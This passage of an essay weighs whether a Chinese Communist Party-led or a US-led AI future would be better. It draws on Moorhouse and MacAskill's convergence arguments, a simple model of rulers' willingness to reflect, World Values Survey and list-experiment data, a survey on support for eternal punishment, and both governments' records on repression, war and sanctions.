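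The blogger Scott Alexander made a bolder version of this argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that if AI compressed thousands of years of progress into a few, most present injustices would no longer serve a purpose. Like OscarD, he thought that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have little reason to repress anyone. Resources would be so abundant that people would have little reason to fight over them. The ruler would need only enough decency not to ruin things and enough sense to take the AI's advice. Alexander thought that Xi, then-President Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met this standard, and he was content to leave any remaining disputes to the National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter.

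Alexander's examples of those disputes included when people could create children and whether they could alter their brains to feel so much pleasure that they would never want to stop. These disputes could matter more than anything else for long-run value, because they would determine how many minds existed across the galaxies and what those minds experienced. They may still look like details to someone who just wants life to be much better than it is now. Alexander was mainly arguing that the choice of ruler is not worth an added risk of extinction, which could be true even if that choice mattered a great deal.

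### A party that has changed before

The CCP committed its worst crimes within living memory, but Tomás B. observed in the thread he started that it has since become a very different organisation. Under Mao, the party collectivised the farms and persecuted landlords as class enemies. Deng Xiaoping began to let markets return in 1978, and in the early 2000s the party opened its membership to private business owners. Locking in the party's values in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, would have preserved a policy that the party condemned as a disaster 15 years later.

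The United States has changed as well. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. He thought some would be glad to find slavery gone, but most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. Either country's opinions in 2026 are probably a poor guide to its next million years.

But change need not bring the two countries closer. In 2018, under Xi, China abolished the limit on presidential terms, which Deng's generation had introduced after Mao. The party had changed partly because Mao died, his policies had left China poor, and China's neighbours were getting rich. AI could remove each of these pressures, and OscarD thought it could also keep values fixed unless the people in power deliberately let them change. The party's past flexibility is therefore reassuring only if a Chinese victory would leave plenty of time before the main decisions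 became irreversible.

### Would reflection lead to the same place?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill reject the view that even a global dictator would probably create a near-best future. Many people seem to believe that he would work out what is valuable, come to care about it, and mostly succeed in achieving it, and the two were surprised by how many of their early readers thought so. They assume, from an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so rulers who ended up with roughly the right values could still miss most of it.

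People today seem to agree about a lot, but this agreement might not last once technology lets them pursue their final aims directly. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy and to have enough money, but these are useful whatever else you want. One society might redesign its members to feel constant bliss, with hardly any desires left, while another might give its members difficult ambitions and help to fulfil them. Each might think the other had wasted its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

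China may not become more liberal as it grows richer, though many other countries have. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this trend may be an accident of history, and that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited modern economies, which would not help them if human labour lost its economic value. Much moral progress also came from people standing up for themselves, which would not reliably protect digital minds designed never to complain.

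Whether two rulers would agree after reflection depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, much as claims about chemistry are. If moral realists are right, a Chinese ruler and an American ruler with superintelligent advisers could both discover the same truths. But those truths might be strange and unwelcome, and the rulers might not act on them. Plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and still don't. If believing a moral truth always pushed people to act on it, a ruler with much to lose would have a reason to avoid learning it.

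Anti-realists think no such independent truths exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on the view that what is right for you depends on what you would want after ideal reflection. This view ties a ruler's morality more closely to his motives, but it gives less reason to expect two rulers to agree. Ethics then has many "free parameters", meaning choices that facts and logic don't settle. Suppose both rulers become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. They still have to decide which experiences are best, including some no human has had, and what kinds of brain or computer to build to produce them. If they also value knowledge or beauty, they have to decide how much pleasure to give up for it. Even the method of reflection involves such choices, because some people trust a strong intuition over an elegant theory and others do the opposite.

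This counts against the hopeful version of the similarity view, but it doesn't favour the United States. If the target is narrow and reflection leads people to widely different views, an American ruler would probably miss it too. The two futures could then look very different and still be worth about the same, each a small fraction of what was possible. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guessed that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is about 5–10% of the best achievable. His estimate covers many kinds of future, most of which have nothing to do with a Chinese or American victory. It also allows for large differences, since a future worth 10% of the best is twice as good as one worth 5%.

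### Rulers who would rather not know

A ruler might not act on the results of reflection even if he had them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. After countless years of impartial thought, you might conclude that your partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's and that the money should go elsewhere, but you would probably still buy the present. Politicians, similarly, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A general secretary could ask a superintelligence how to strengthen socialism, and a president could ask how to put America first, without either asking whether he should.

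Even a ruler who did listen might not be persuaded. An argument that would change his mind after a million years of study might make no sense to him after an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

The behaviour of the very rich gives only weak support for the idea that a ruler who already had everything he wanted for himself would spend the rest on other people. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as a ruler's wish for a shrine to himself in every galaxy, or for more galaxies than his rival.

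Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss "blockers", which could prevent a near-best future even if rulers were willing to pursue it. Competition might shape the future more than anyone's choices. A false idea might be so appealing that everyone adopted it and nobody ever reconsidered it. Or an early decision might already have ruled out the best options.

They put more hope in trade than in universal agreement. If most people wanted a comfortable human civilisation and a few wanted to spread as much happiness as possible through the universe, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, but the minority would need some power or resources to bargain with.

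A small ruling group makes this less likely. Suppose that one person in a thousand would hold the best moral view after reflection, and that rulers were a random sample of humanity. The chance that at least one of the seven members of the CCP's top committee would hold it is 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7%. For the 535 voting members of the US Congress, the chance is about 41%. Real rulers are not a random sample, and a US president might seize control and leave Congress with no say. But the calculation shows how quickly minority views disappear as power becomes concentrated.

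### What a pleasant future could miss

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* makes a related case for preferring an American lead. OscarD expects the average person in a CCP-led future to live fairly well, partly because a superintelligence could manage a planned economy without catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward. But he thinks it would still miss most of the achievable value, because the best futures probably depend on moral ideas that few people take seriously today. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West, and that liberal democracies are still better at taking new ideas seriously.

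A pleasant future could still fall far short of what was possible. For example, the party might fill a billion planets with healthy, prosperous families but leave another 99 billion empty because its official doctrine holds that digital minds have no value. Nobody would suffer, and most people would be content. But if each empty planet could have supported as many digital minds as a settled planet has people, with equally good lives, this future would contain only 1% of the good lives it might have had. A free society might make the same mistake, but its critics would have a better chance of correcting it.

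OscarD's history is open to an objection that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise about moral progress in general, which is that our values are products of the process we are judging. A Westerner who measures progress by Western values will naturally find that the West has made most of it. One reply to OscarD mentioned Mohism, a Chinese school of thought from the fifth century BC. Its followers judged conduct by its benefit to everyone, more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. OscarD noted that Soviet attitudes to women's work were arguably ahead of Western ones, and conceded that his view of Chinese philosophy rested partly on impressions.

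These objections weaken the claim that the best moral ideas come from the West, but they have little effect on the claim that a society needs open argument to discover its mistakes. A society whose best ideas came from Mozi, the founder of Mohism, would need open argument just as much. The argument from pluralism is therefore a stronger case against one-party rule than for Western culture.

Pluralism has risks too, because it protects bad ideas along with good ones. Another reply to OscarD pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is also far more common in the West. The same commenter worried that Western subcultures might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. Some of these subcultures might create minds in order to mistreat them. A party that controlled everything could forbid this if it wanted to.

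Groups with different values can also threaten one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good from trade. Such threats would be less common under a single ruler, but his subjects would be at his mercy.

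Democracy does not guarantee that anyone reflects, either. People may vote to show loyalty to their group, and a majority may ban something that a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, these drugs may be among the best things money can buy. A future electorate might ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural.

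One commenter on OscarD's post thought the comparison should focus on how the leaders approach moral questions. If only a few people hold power, it matters a great deal how they decide what to do and whether they would try to become wiser if technology allowed it. OscarD replied that superhumanly wise advice might matter more than improving the leaders themselves. But the leaders would still have to want this advice and be willing to act on it.

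### How much depends on willingness to reflect

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a future is worth 1 if its rulers reflect freely and act on the results. If they don't, it is worth 0.6 under the United States and 0.3 under China. If *p* is the probability that the rulers do both and *s* is the future's value if they don't, the expected value is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

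If each country's rulers have a 0.8 probability of reflecting, the US-led future has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the China-led future has one of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The similarity view is most plausible here, where the expected values differ by only 0.06 even though the starting values differ by 0.3.

Now suppose China's rulers would reflect with a probability of only 0.2. The value of the China-led future falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is 0.48 below the American figure. Giving China the American starting value would raise it to 0.68, compared with 0.86 if China instead had the American willingness to reflect. In this example, willingness to reflect matters more than starting values.

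A difference in how likely each winner is to reflect on its values could also reverse the ranking. If China's rulers reflected with a probability of 0.8 and America's with a probability below 0.65, the China-led future would be better, despite its much worse starting values. So someone who favors a US-led future because they think American values are better also needs a reason to believe an American winner would be willing to revise them.

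The example assumes that free reflection leads everyone to the best possible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. Suppose instead that reflection leads to a future worth only 0.6. The US-led future would then be worth 0.6 whether or not its rulers reflected. The China-led future would be worth 0.36 if its rulers had a 0.2 probability of reflecting, and 0.54 if they had a 0.8 probability. Giving China the American starting value would now help more than raising that probability, since it would close the gap completely. The less we expect rulers to converge on something good, the more their starting values matter. With these numbers, willingness to reflect matters more than starting values only if reflection leads to a future worth more than 0.7.

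## How far apart are Chinese and American people's values?

If reflection would not bring Chinese and American rulers to the same moral views, the values they start with matter a great deal. Rulers rarely reveal what they privately want, but researchers have surveyed both publics for decades. Chinese and American people give similar answers about democracy in the abstract and very different ones about freedom and security. The Chinese answers are harder to interpret because China's government punishes dissent.

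### What people tell interviewers

The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, puts the same questions to people around the world. Its seventh wave reached the United States in spring 2017 and China in summer 2018, so the answers predate the pandemic and Donald Trump's second term. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish this year, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. King's College London's *Democracy in theory and practice* (2023) compares the seventh-wave results for 24 countries, including these:

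| Share of respondents who | China (2018) | US (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| call democracy a good way to govern their country | 91% | 85% |
| find it important to live in a democracy | 83% | 71% |
| approve of a strong leader who ignores the legislature and elections | 41% | 38% |
| approve of army rule | 41% | 21% |
| approve of experts making decisions instead of the government | 37% | 52% |
| approve of religious law without parties or elections | 5% | 19% |
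| think obedience to rulers is essential to democracy | 42% | 26% |
| have confidence in elections | 59% | 39% |
| call their own country highly democratic | 48% | 28% |
| are highly satisfied with their political system | 57% | 12% |

Chinese and American people support strong leaders almost equally, and Americans are more in favor of letting experts make decisions. These results fit poorly with the view that Americans love self-government and Chinese people prefer to be ruled. American support for a strong leader also rose from 24% in 1995 to 38% in 2017, and support for army rule rose from 6% to 21%.

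The gap on the importance of democracy is smaller than it looks. King's College London counted any answer from 8 upwards, on a scale from 1 to 10, as "important". Unweighted counts from the World Values Survey's *Importance of democracy (Q250)* (2023) for China and *Importance of democracy (Q250)* (2024) for the US show that about 48% of respondents in each country gave the highest score. But 35% of Chinese respondents chose 8 or 9, compared with 24% of Americans, and Americans were three times as likely as Chinese respondents to choose 5.

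The word "democracy" may also mean different things in the two countries. The CCP describes its system as a democracy and lists democracy among its "core socialist values", so a Chinese respondent can praise democracy and mean the present government. Americans may be unusual, though not alone, in thinking first of elections. The Democracy Perception Index, a poll of more than 94,000 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026, included a question about democracy's main purpose. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026) reports that better living standards came first in 62% of the countries, and freely choosing the government in only 10%.

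The two publics differ much more on whether they would choose freedom or security. Interviewers told respondents that most people consider both important, then had them pick one (*Trading off Liberty and Safety* reproduces the wording). Nearly 75% of Americans picked freedom, by far the highest share of any country in *Freedom or Security*, a data project based on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. China's share was among the lowest. Americans also preferred freedom to equality, by 76% to 23%, according to the survey's *Freedom and Equality* (2024).

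This is the best evidence in the survey that the two peoples want different things. It matters for lock-in because people who put security first may be more willing to accept an order that nobody can change. But the question does not specify how much freedom one would give up, or for how much security. An American who has never seen serious disorder and a Chinese pensioner who remembers the Cultural Revolution could weigh freedom and security in the same way and still answer differently, because they imagine different dangers.

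Chinese respondents are also more trusting, with more than 60% telling the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 40% of Americans. Some may have been thinking of neighbours and colleagues, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat foreigners. The evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. An American commenter, robo, wrote in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. However, American voters have twice elected a president who campaigned on that slogan. Another commenter, martinkunev, was uneasy about American concern for the rest of the world because many Americans seemed to him to believe they know what is good for other people.

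### Who deserves to suffer forever?

Questions about government don't cover some of the preferences that could do the most harm if people had the power to act on them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how dogmatic and violent movements could spoil the long-run future, includes a survey on whether evil people should suffer forever. The survey covered 3,082 adults in China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One item said that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two others were about a man-made system with the same purpose.

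People often agree with such statements without thinking, so the researchers checked whether their answers were consistent. They counted people as supporting eternal punishment only if they agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. By this test, support was about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States, depending on the statement. One of the researchers gave these figures in a reply to OscarD, after another commenter argued that belief in eternal punishment was a Western problem. The result is more surprising because most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

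The researchers acknowledge that the data are poor. They kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents, after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age or contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved eternal pain. Before the filtering, a quarter of the Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. Afterwards, a quarter said that at least 10% did.

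Random clicking cannot explain the remaining results. Someone who answered at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that we should create hell, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", and a near certainty of choosing at least 1%. The chance of giving all three answers is about 4%, well below the figure for either country. Other kinds of carelessness are harder to rule out. "Forever" was the last option on its list, so a person who always clicked the last option would pass the consistency test. Others may have used the questions to express disapproval of evil.

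The comparison between countries is weaker still. The main American and British samples came from one online platform, Prolific, and the Chinese sample came from another, Positly. The main American sample was less religious than the country, with 39% atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of the Americans on Positly, which is closer to the national figure. The samples were also small. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have had about 180 respondents, and the gap of five or six percentage points between China and the US would have a margin of error of about seven points.

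The survey suggests that a substantial minority in both countries has vengeful wishes, at least on a questionnaire, where answers have no consequences. This is evidence against the assumption that a secular public would have no such wishes, but it does not establish that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans.

### Animals and strangers

A society's concern for animals might indicate how it would treat digital minds, which would also be unlike us and unable to vote. OscarD thought Western countries were more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though he acknowledged that American factory farming is awful. He also considered another explanation, that kindness to animals is a luxury that comes with wealth and China hasn't been rich long enough to develop it.

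The law gives some support to his first impression. China has long lacked a general national law against cruelty to animals, while every American state has one. But the American laws mostly protect pets. The United States slaughters around ten billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and its federal law on humane slaughter does not cover poultry. If a future government treated most digital minds as Americans treat chickens, it would help them little that a few others were treated as Americans treat dogs. The main American advantage would be that campaigners are freer to object.

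The figures on charity look more decisive, though the gap may partly reflect income rather than values. In one ranking of 24 large countries, Americans gave 1.44% of GDP to charity and Chinese people gave 0.03%, the lowest share. Using shares of GDP adjusts for the American economy's greater size, but households that spend most of their income on necessities can still spare a smaller share of it.

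Custom and politics probably explain much of the rest. A commenter who replied to OscarD had tried to persuade Chinese acquaintances to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. They usually told him that this was the local government's job. He wrote that people in China expect families or the state to do much of what charities do in the West, and that scandals at the Chinese Red Cross had made many donors wary. The Nordic countries, which have generous welfare states, also rank fairly low.

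These objections have different implications for the long run. People who pay taxes to support the poor help strangers, as donors do, so state provision can express the same concern. Supporting one's parents is admirable, but it does nothing for beings who have no relatives among the powerful. However, a large part of American giving goes to churches, which often serve the donors' own communities. The ranking mostly measures how each country organises help, and OscarD himself put little weight on it.

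### Answers given under censorship

Nearly all of this evidence relies on people saying what they think, which is riskier in China. The interview method adds to the problem, because it takes some courage to tell a stranger in person that one's government is undemocratic. Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey spoke to an interviewer in person, according to the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* (2021), while the Americans answered by phone or online, according to *About the Data*.

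Political scientists use list experiments to work around this fear. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees, say, three harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second group's is 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has revealed their own opinion.

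Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments online for *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019). Support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a similar pattern in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did so in the list experiments. The true figure could be lower, because some people may not trust even this method, or higher, because respondents who count carelessly blur the difference between the groups.

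A rough correction for dishonest answers reverses one comparison but not the other. Taking 25 points off the 57% of Chinese respondents who were highly satisfied with their political system leaves 32%, still far above the American 12%. The same correction lowers Chinese confidence in elections from 59% to 34%, slightly below the American figure. Nobody knows whether a correction for one question fits another, and people have less reason to lie about whether strangers are trustworthy than about the party.

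List experiments reduce the effect of fear on survey answers, but censorship also affects what people sincerely believe. Someone who has never read an independent account of the party's record may sincerely support it, yet change his mind after reading one. In the 2026 Democracy Perception Index, Chinese respondents rated their country highly for the rule of law and even for peaceful transfers of power, although voters there have never been able to replace the ruling party. According to Democracy Without Borders, the pollsters warn that such answers may reflect the information a state allows its citizens. For the long-run future, the important question is what people would want if they knew more, and sincere answers given under censorship are a poor guide to that.

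National averages also hide disagreement within China. *China's Ideological Spectrum* (Pan and Xu, 2018), which analysed a large online survey, found that people who preferred authoritarian rule were also more likely to support nationalism, state control of the economy and traditional social values. Those who preferred democratic institutions tended to favour markets and be less nationalistic, and were more common among richer and better-educated people and in more developed provinces. An online sample does not represent the whole country, and these views were only loosely linked. Still, some Chinese people seem to be closer politically to American liberals than to their own neighbours.

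### What Taiwan can show

Six months earlier, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, JenniferRM had also discussed Taiwan, OscarD's example of Chinese culture without Communist rule. She cited it as proof that Chinese people are capable of self-government, and thought that from a distance it looked better run than America. She blamed the mainland's political habits on the decades of party rule since 1949 and on the emperors before 1912, who in her view taught people to submit to power. Mitchell Porter replied that the old order also had a moral side, since under the "mandate of heaven" an oppressive ruler lost his right to rule and revolt became justified.

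Taiwan's history is more informative than its present condition. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that fled there after losing the civil war, kept the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Its cultural heritage was much the same in 1996 as in 1986, so it can't have made either dictatorship or democracy inevitable. Taiwan passed a national animal protection law in 1998, soon after it became a democracy. By then it was also much richer than the mainland, so the law could be a result of wealth, which is OscarD's explanation, or of democracy.

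Taiwan disproves the claim that Chinese culture rules out liberal democracy, but one case can't show how likely democracy is or whether the culture makes it harder to achieve. Taiwan has about 23 million people, spent 50 years under Japanese rule, and depended on the United States for protection, which gave its leaders a reason to please Washington. A mainland without the CCP would share none of those circumstances. Singapore, where most people are of Chinese descent, is richer than Taiwan, yet the same party has governed it since 1959.

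People's survey answers about strong leaders in general may be a poor guide to what they will do when one appears. In the seventh wave, 67% of South Koreans approved of a strong leader who ignores the legislature and elections, far more than in China. But when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, crowds gathered outside the National Assembly and its members voted the decree down within hours.

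### If only a few people direct the AI

Public opinion would matter much less if a handful of leaders controlled an obedient superintelligence. If each country chose its ruler by lottery, the chance of picking a supporter of eternal punishment would be roughly 12% in the United States and 17% in China, based on the punishment survey. That difference matters, but the risk would be alarming in both countries.

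Unlike lottery winners, real leaders have usually sought power, and they may be unusual in other ways too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* found that the wish to create hell correlated modestly (about 0.25 to 0.37) with sadism scores and dogmatic attitudes. If ruthless people are better at reaching the top, rulers could be more vengeful than their publics. The essay also notes that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick as answering a survey question. A ruler's thoughtless wish for hell might then have consequences that a voter's survey answer does not.

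The values of more than a billion people would count again if a leader chose to consult the public, or asked an AI to work out what everyone would want after reflection. Otherwise, the public's values would have the most influence before the leader's control was complete, while he still needed engineers to train the system and officers to put it in charge of the weapons. An engineer who ranks freedom above security may be more likely to refuse, and judging by the survey evidence, such engineers are probably easier to find in California than in Beijing. But the interviewers only asked which of the two people valued more, and Americans risked nothing by answering. An engineer who refused an order could lose his career in either country, and perhaps his liberty in China.

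## What do the two governments' records show?

A government's past conduct is better evidence of how it would use great power than survey answers are. China's government has been far more repressive at home than the American one, while the United States has used much more force abroad. Their records on sharing wealth are more similar than one might expect given that China's government calls itself communist.

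### Repression in China

The worst abuses under Xi have taken place in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Xi began a campaign against "violent terrorism" there in 2014, and repression became much harsher after the party appointed Chen Quanguo as regional chief in August 2016. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the authorities then detained an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps. Xinjiang has just under 12 million Uyghurs, so the camps held about one in twelve.

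The UN Human Rights Office's *OHCHR Assessment of human rights concerns in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* (2022) drew heavily on the Chinese government's own laws, policies and data. Its investigators also interviewed 26 former detainees. Two-thirds described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. The investigators found an unusually sharp rise in sterilisations and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

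China rejected the findings and described the camps as voluntary vocational schools that helped to prevent terrorism. Twenty-six former detainees are also a small and unrepresentative sample of a million. But *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual rating of political freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, recounts internal documents that journalists published in 2022. The documents describe armed guards with orders to shoot anyone who escaped, which contradicts China's claim that attendance was voluntary.

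The camps had reportedly stopped operating by 2020, but many detainees went on to prison or forced labour. Using official figures, Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison. It also cited an estimate that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang lost contact with their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of the detentions. In February 2026 the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, deplored China's failure to follow up on his office's recommendations, according to AFP's *UN rights chief unhappy with China's failure to improve Uyghur rights* (2026).

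Xinjiang is evidence against OscarD's suggestion that the Chinese Communist Party would leave people alone if it had nothing to fear. The party did have something to fear there, because Uyghur militants had carried out deadly attacks. But Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population and could never have overthrown the party. It responded by trying to change a whole people's religion, language and birth rate. If the party reacts like this to a small threat, it would have to feel very secure before it left people alone.

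In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong could keep its freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. It broke that promise in 2020, when it responded to a year of huge protests by imposing a national security law that made much of the opposition illegal. The newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai has since received a 20-year sentence, which the UN rights office condemned on 9 February 2026, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *United Nations Rights Chief Should Address Beijing’s Deepening Repression* (2026). Two days later, a court convicted the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in exile. ISHR's *United Nations Rights Chief Should Address Beijing's Deepening Repression* (2026) calls this collective punishment. American promises can fail too, as when the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Other countries would have little reason to trust either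 power's promises once nobody could enforce them.

Censorship protects the Chinese Communist Party from criticism of its record. The authorities send news outlets daily instructions and block thousands of websites, and at least 50 journalists were in prison in December 2025, according to Freedom House. Police arrested the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan again soon after she finished a four-year sentence, and in September 2025 she received another four years. Censorship also distorts any comparison between the two governments' records, because reporters, lawsuits and leaks often expose American abuses, while some Chinese abuses may never become known.

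Under the one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, officials fined families, forced women to have abortions and carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. The policy lowered births less than many people assume. They had already fallen from about six per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1977, partly because the government had made people marry later. American states also sterilised some 60,000 people under eugenics laws in the 20th century, but they never tried to limit the size of every family. The one-child policy matters for the long run because whoever controls a superintelligence may get to decide which digital minds exist, and how many, and the Chinese Communist Party has already claimed a similar right over how many children a billion people could have.

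The pandemic lockdowns are harder to judge. In spring 2022, officials confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food. But strict controls had kept China's death toll far below America's. Jackson Wagner, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, saw the lockdowns as typical of a government that puts the good of the majority above individual freedom. The government dropped the policy in December 2022, a few weeks after protests in many cities, so public anger may have changed even Xi's mind, though the policy was also damaging the economy. Outside researchers think more than a million people died in the wave of infections that followed.

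### Repression in the United States

The United States imprisons a larger share of its people than China does, with commonly cited rates of about 541 and 165 per 100,000. The Chinese figure leaves out the Xinjiang camps, but adding a million detainees would raise it only to about 236. But national averages can obscure extreme repression of a small group. At their height, the camps alone held Uyghurs at about 15 times the overall US imprisonment rate.

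American prisons hold Black people at roughly five times the rate of white people, and many states also take away prisoners' right to vote. Most American prisoners have had a lawyer and know the charges against them, although the great majority plead guilty instead of risking a longer sentence at trial. Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants, and the police can hold suspects in secret for months. American prisoners are also much less likely than Chinese prisoners to be in prison for criticising the government, so the number of American prisoners is better evidence that American justice is harsh than that Americans can't speak freely.

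American agencies have spied on their own citizens too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress ended the programme two years later. Foreigners have much weaker protection, because American law has let agencies collect their communications abroad without individual warrants. When Anthropic said it would not support mass *domestic* surveillance, one LessWrong commenter from outside the United States noticed the same gap and objected. Several Americans replied that foreigners should worry less about American surveillance.

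Non-citizens in the United States have also become more vulnerable. Freedom House reports that the Trump administration's summary deportations led to scores of lawsuits in 2025. That March, the government sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, although a judge had ordered the planes to turn back. By the end of the year, it was holding more than 60,000 people in immigration detention. Trump also ordered an end to automatic citizenship for the American-born children of people in the country illegally or temporarily. A lower court struck the order down, and the administration appealed to the Supreme Court.

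American courts offered partial protection of a kind Uyghurs have never had. Many of the hundreds of lawsuits against the administration succeeded at first, but the Supreme Court then often let the disputed measures continue until a final ruling.

### How experts score freedom

Freedom House turns judgments like these into a score out of 100. It awards each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. Outside analysts assess each country, advisers check their conclusions, and Freedom House staff agree the final scores with them. The 2026 scores cover events in 2025:

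| | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights (out of 40) | −2 | 32 |
| Civil liberties (out of 60) | 11 | 49 |
| Total (out of 100) | 9 | 81 |

China's figure is negative because its only political rights point, for its efforts against corruption, was outweighed by a special deduction of three points for deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of regions such as Xinjiang. The total excludes Hong Kong and Tibet, which have separate scores. Tibet's score is 0, according to the International Campaign for Tibet's *Freedom House report shows no reprieve in intense repression in Tibet* (2026).

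The American score on Freedom House's index was 93 in 2005 and fell by three points in the past year alone. It is now the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). Critics have long suspected Freedom House of favouring the United States, partly because it received much of its money from the American government. The score fell despite any such bias, which would have to be very large to explain the 72-point gap with China.

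V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, instead sends detailed questions to several thousand experts. It aims to have at least five answer each question about a country, and uses a statistical model to correct for experts who mark more strictly than others. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines a rescaled electoral score *E* with a score *L* for legal limits on the government: 0.25*E* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*EL*. Because of the last term, good courts raise the index less where elections are a sham. For 2024, the year before Trump returned to office, the index was about 0.75 for the United States and 0.04 for China.

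Both organisations measure how free people are within a country's borders, so the invasion of Iraq, which harmed Iraqis, did not lower the American score. The scores leave out how a government treats people in other countries, which is the conduct that might affect those people most.

### War, intervention and sanctions

Since 1949, the United States has fought major wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, along with many smaller ones. It helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. China took Tibet by force in 1950 and 1951. It fought the United States and its allies in the Korean War, India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. Since then it has had clashes over islands and the Indian border, but no major war.

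Foreign forces backed by China or the United States committed some of the worst violence. Mao's government armed revolutionaries across South-East Asia, and China was the main foreign supporter of the Khmer Rouge, who caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million Cambodians. The United States supported the Indonesian army as it oversaw the killing of some 500,000 suspected communists in 1965 and 1966. Both countries' records abroad look much worse when the violence of these allies is included.

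The United States also uses sanctions much more than China does. Because so much trade uses dollars, it can cut a person or country off from most of the world's banks. It has used this power against Chinese officials over the abuses in Xinjiang, but in 2025 it also imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. It has kept an embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s. China tends to punish countries less openly. It obstructed imports of Norwegian salmon after the Nobel committee honoured a Chinese dissident in 2010, and put heavy duties on Australian wine and barley after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid.

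China also pressures people abroad. Some Uyghurs who returned to visit their families told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had pressed them for information about activists overseas. A China-led order could silence people this way without using military force.

### Are prisoners and war deaths the right measures?

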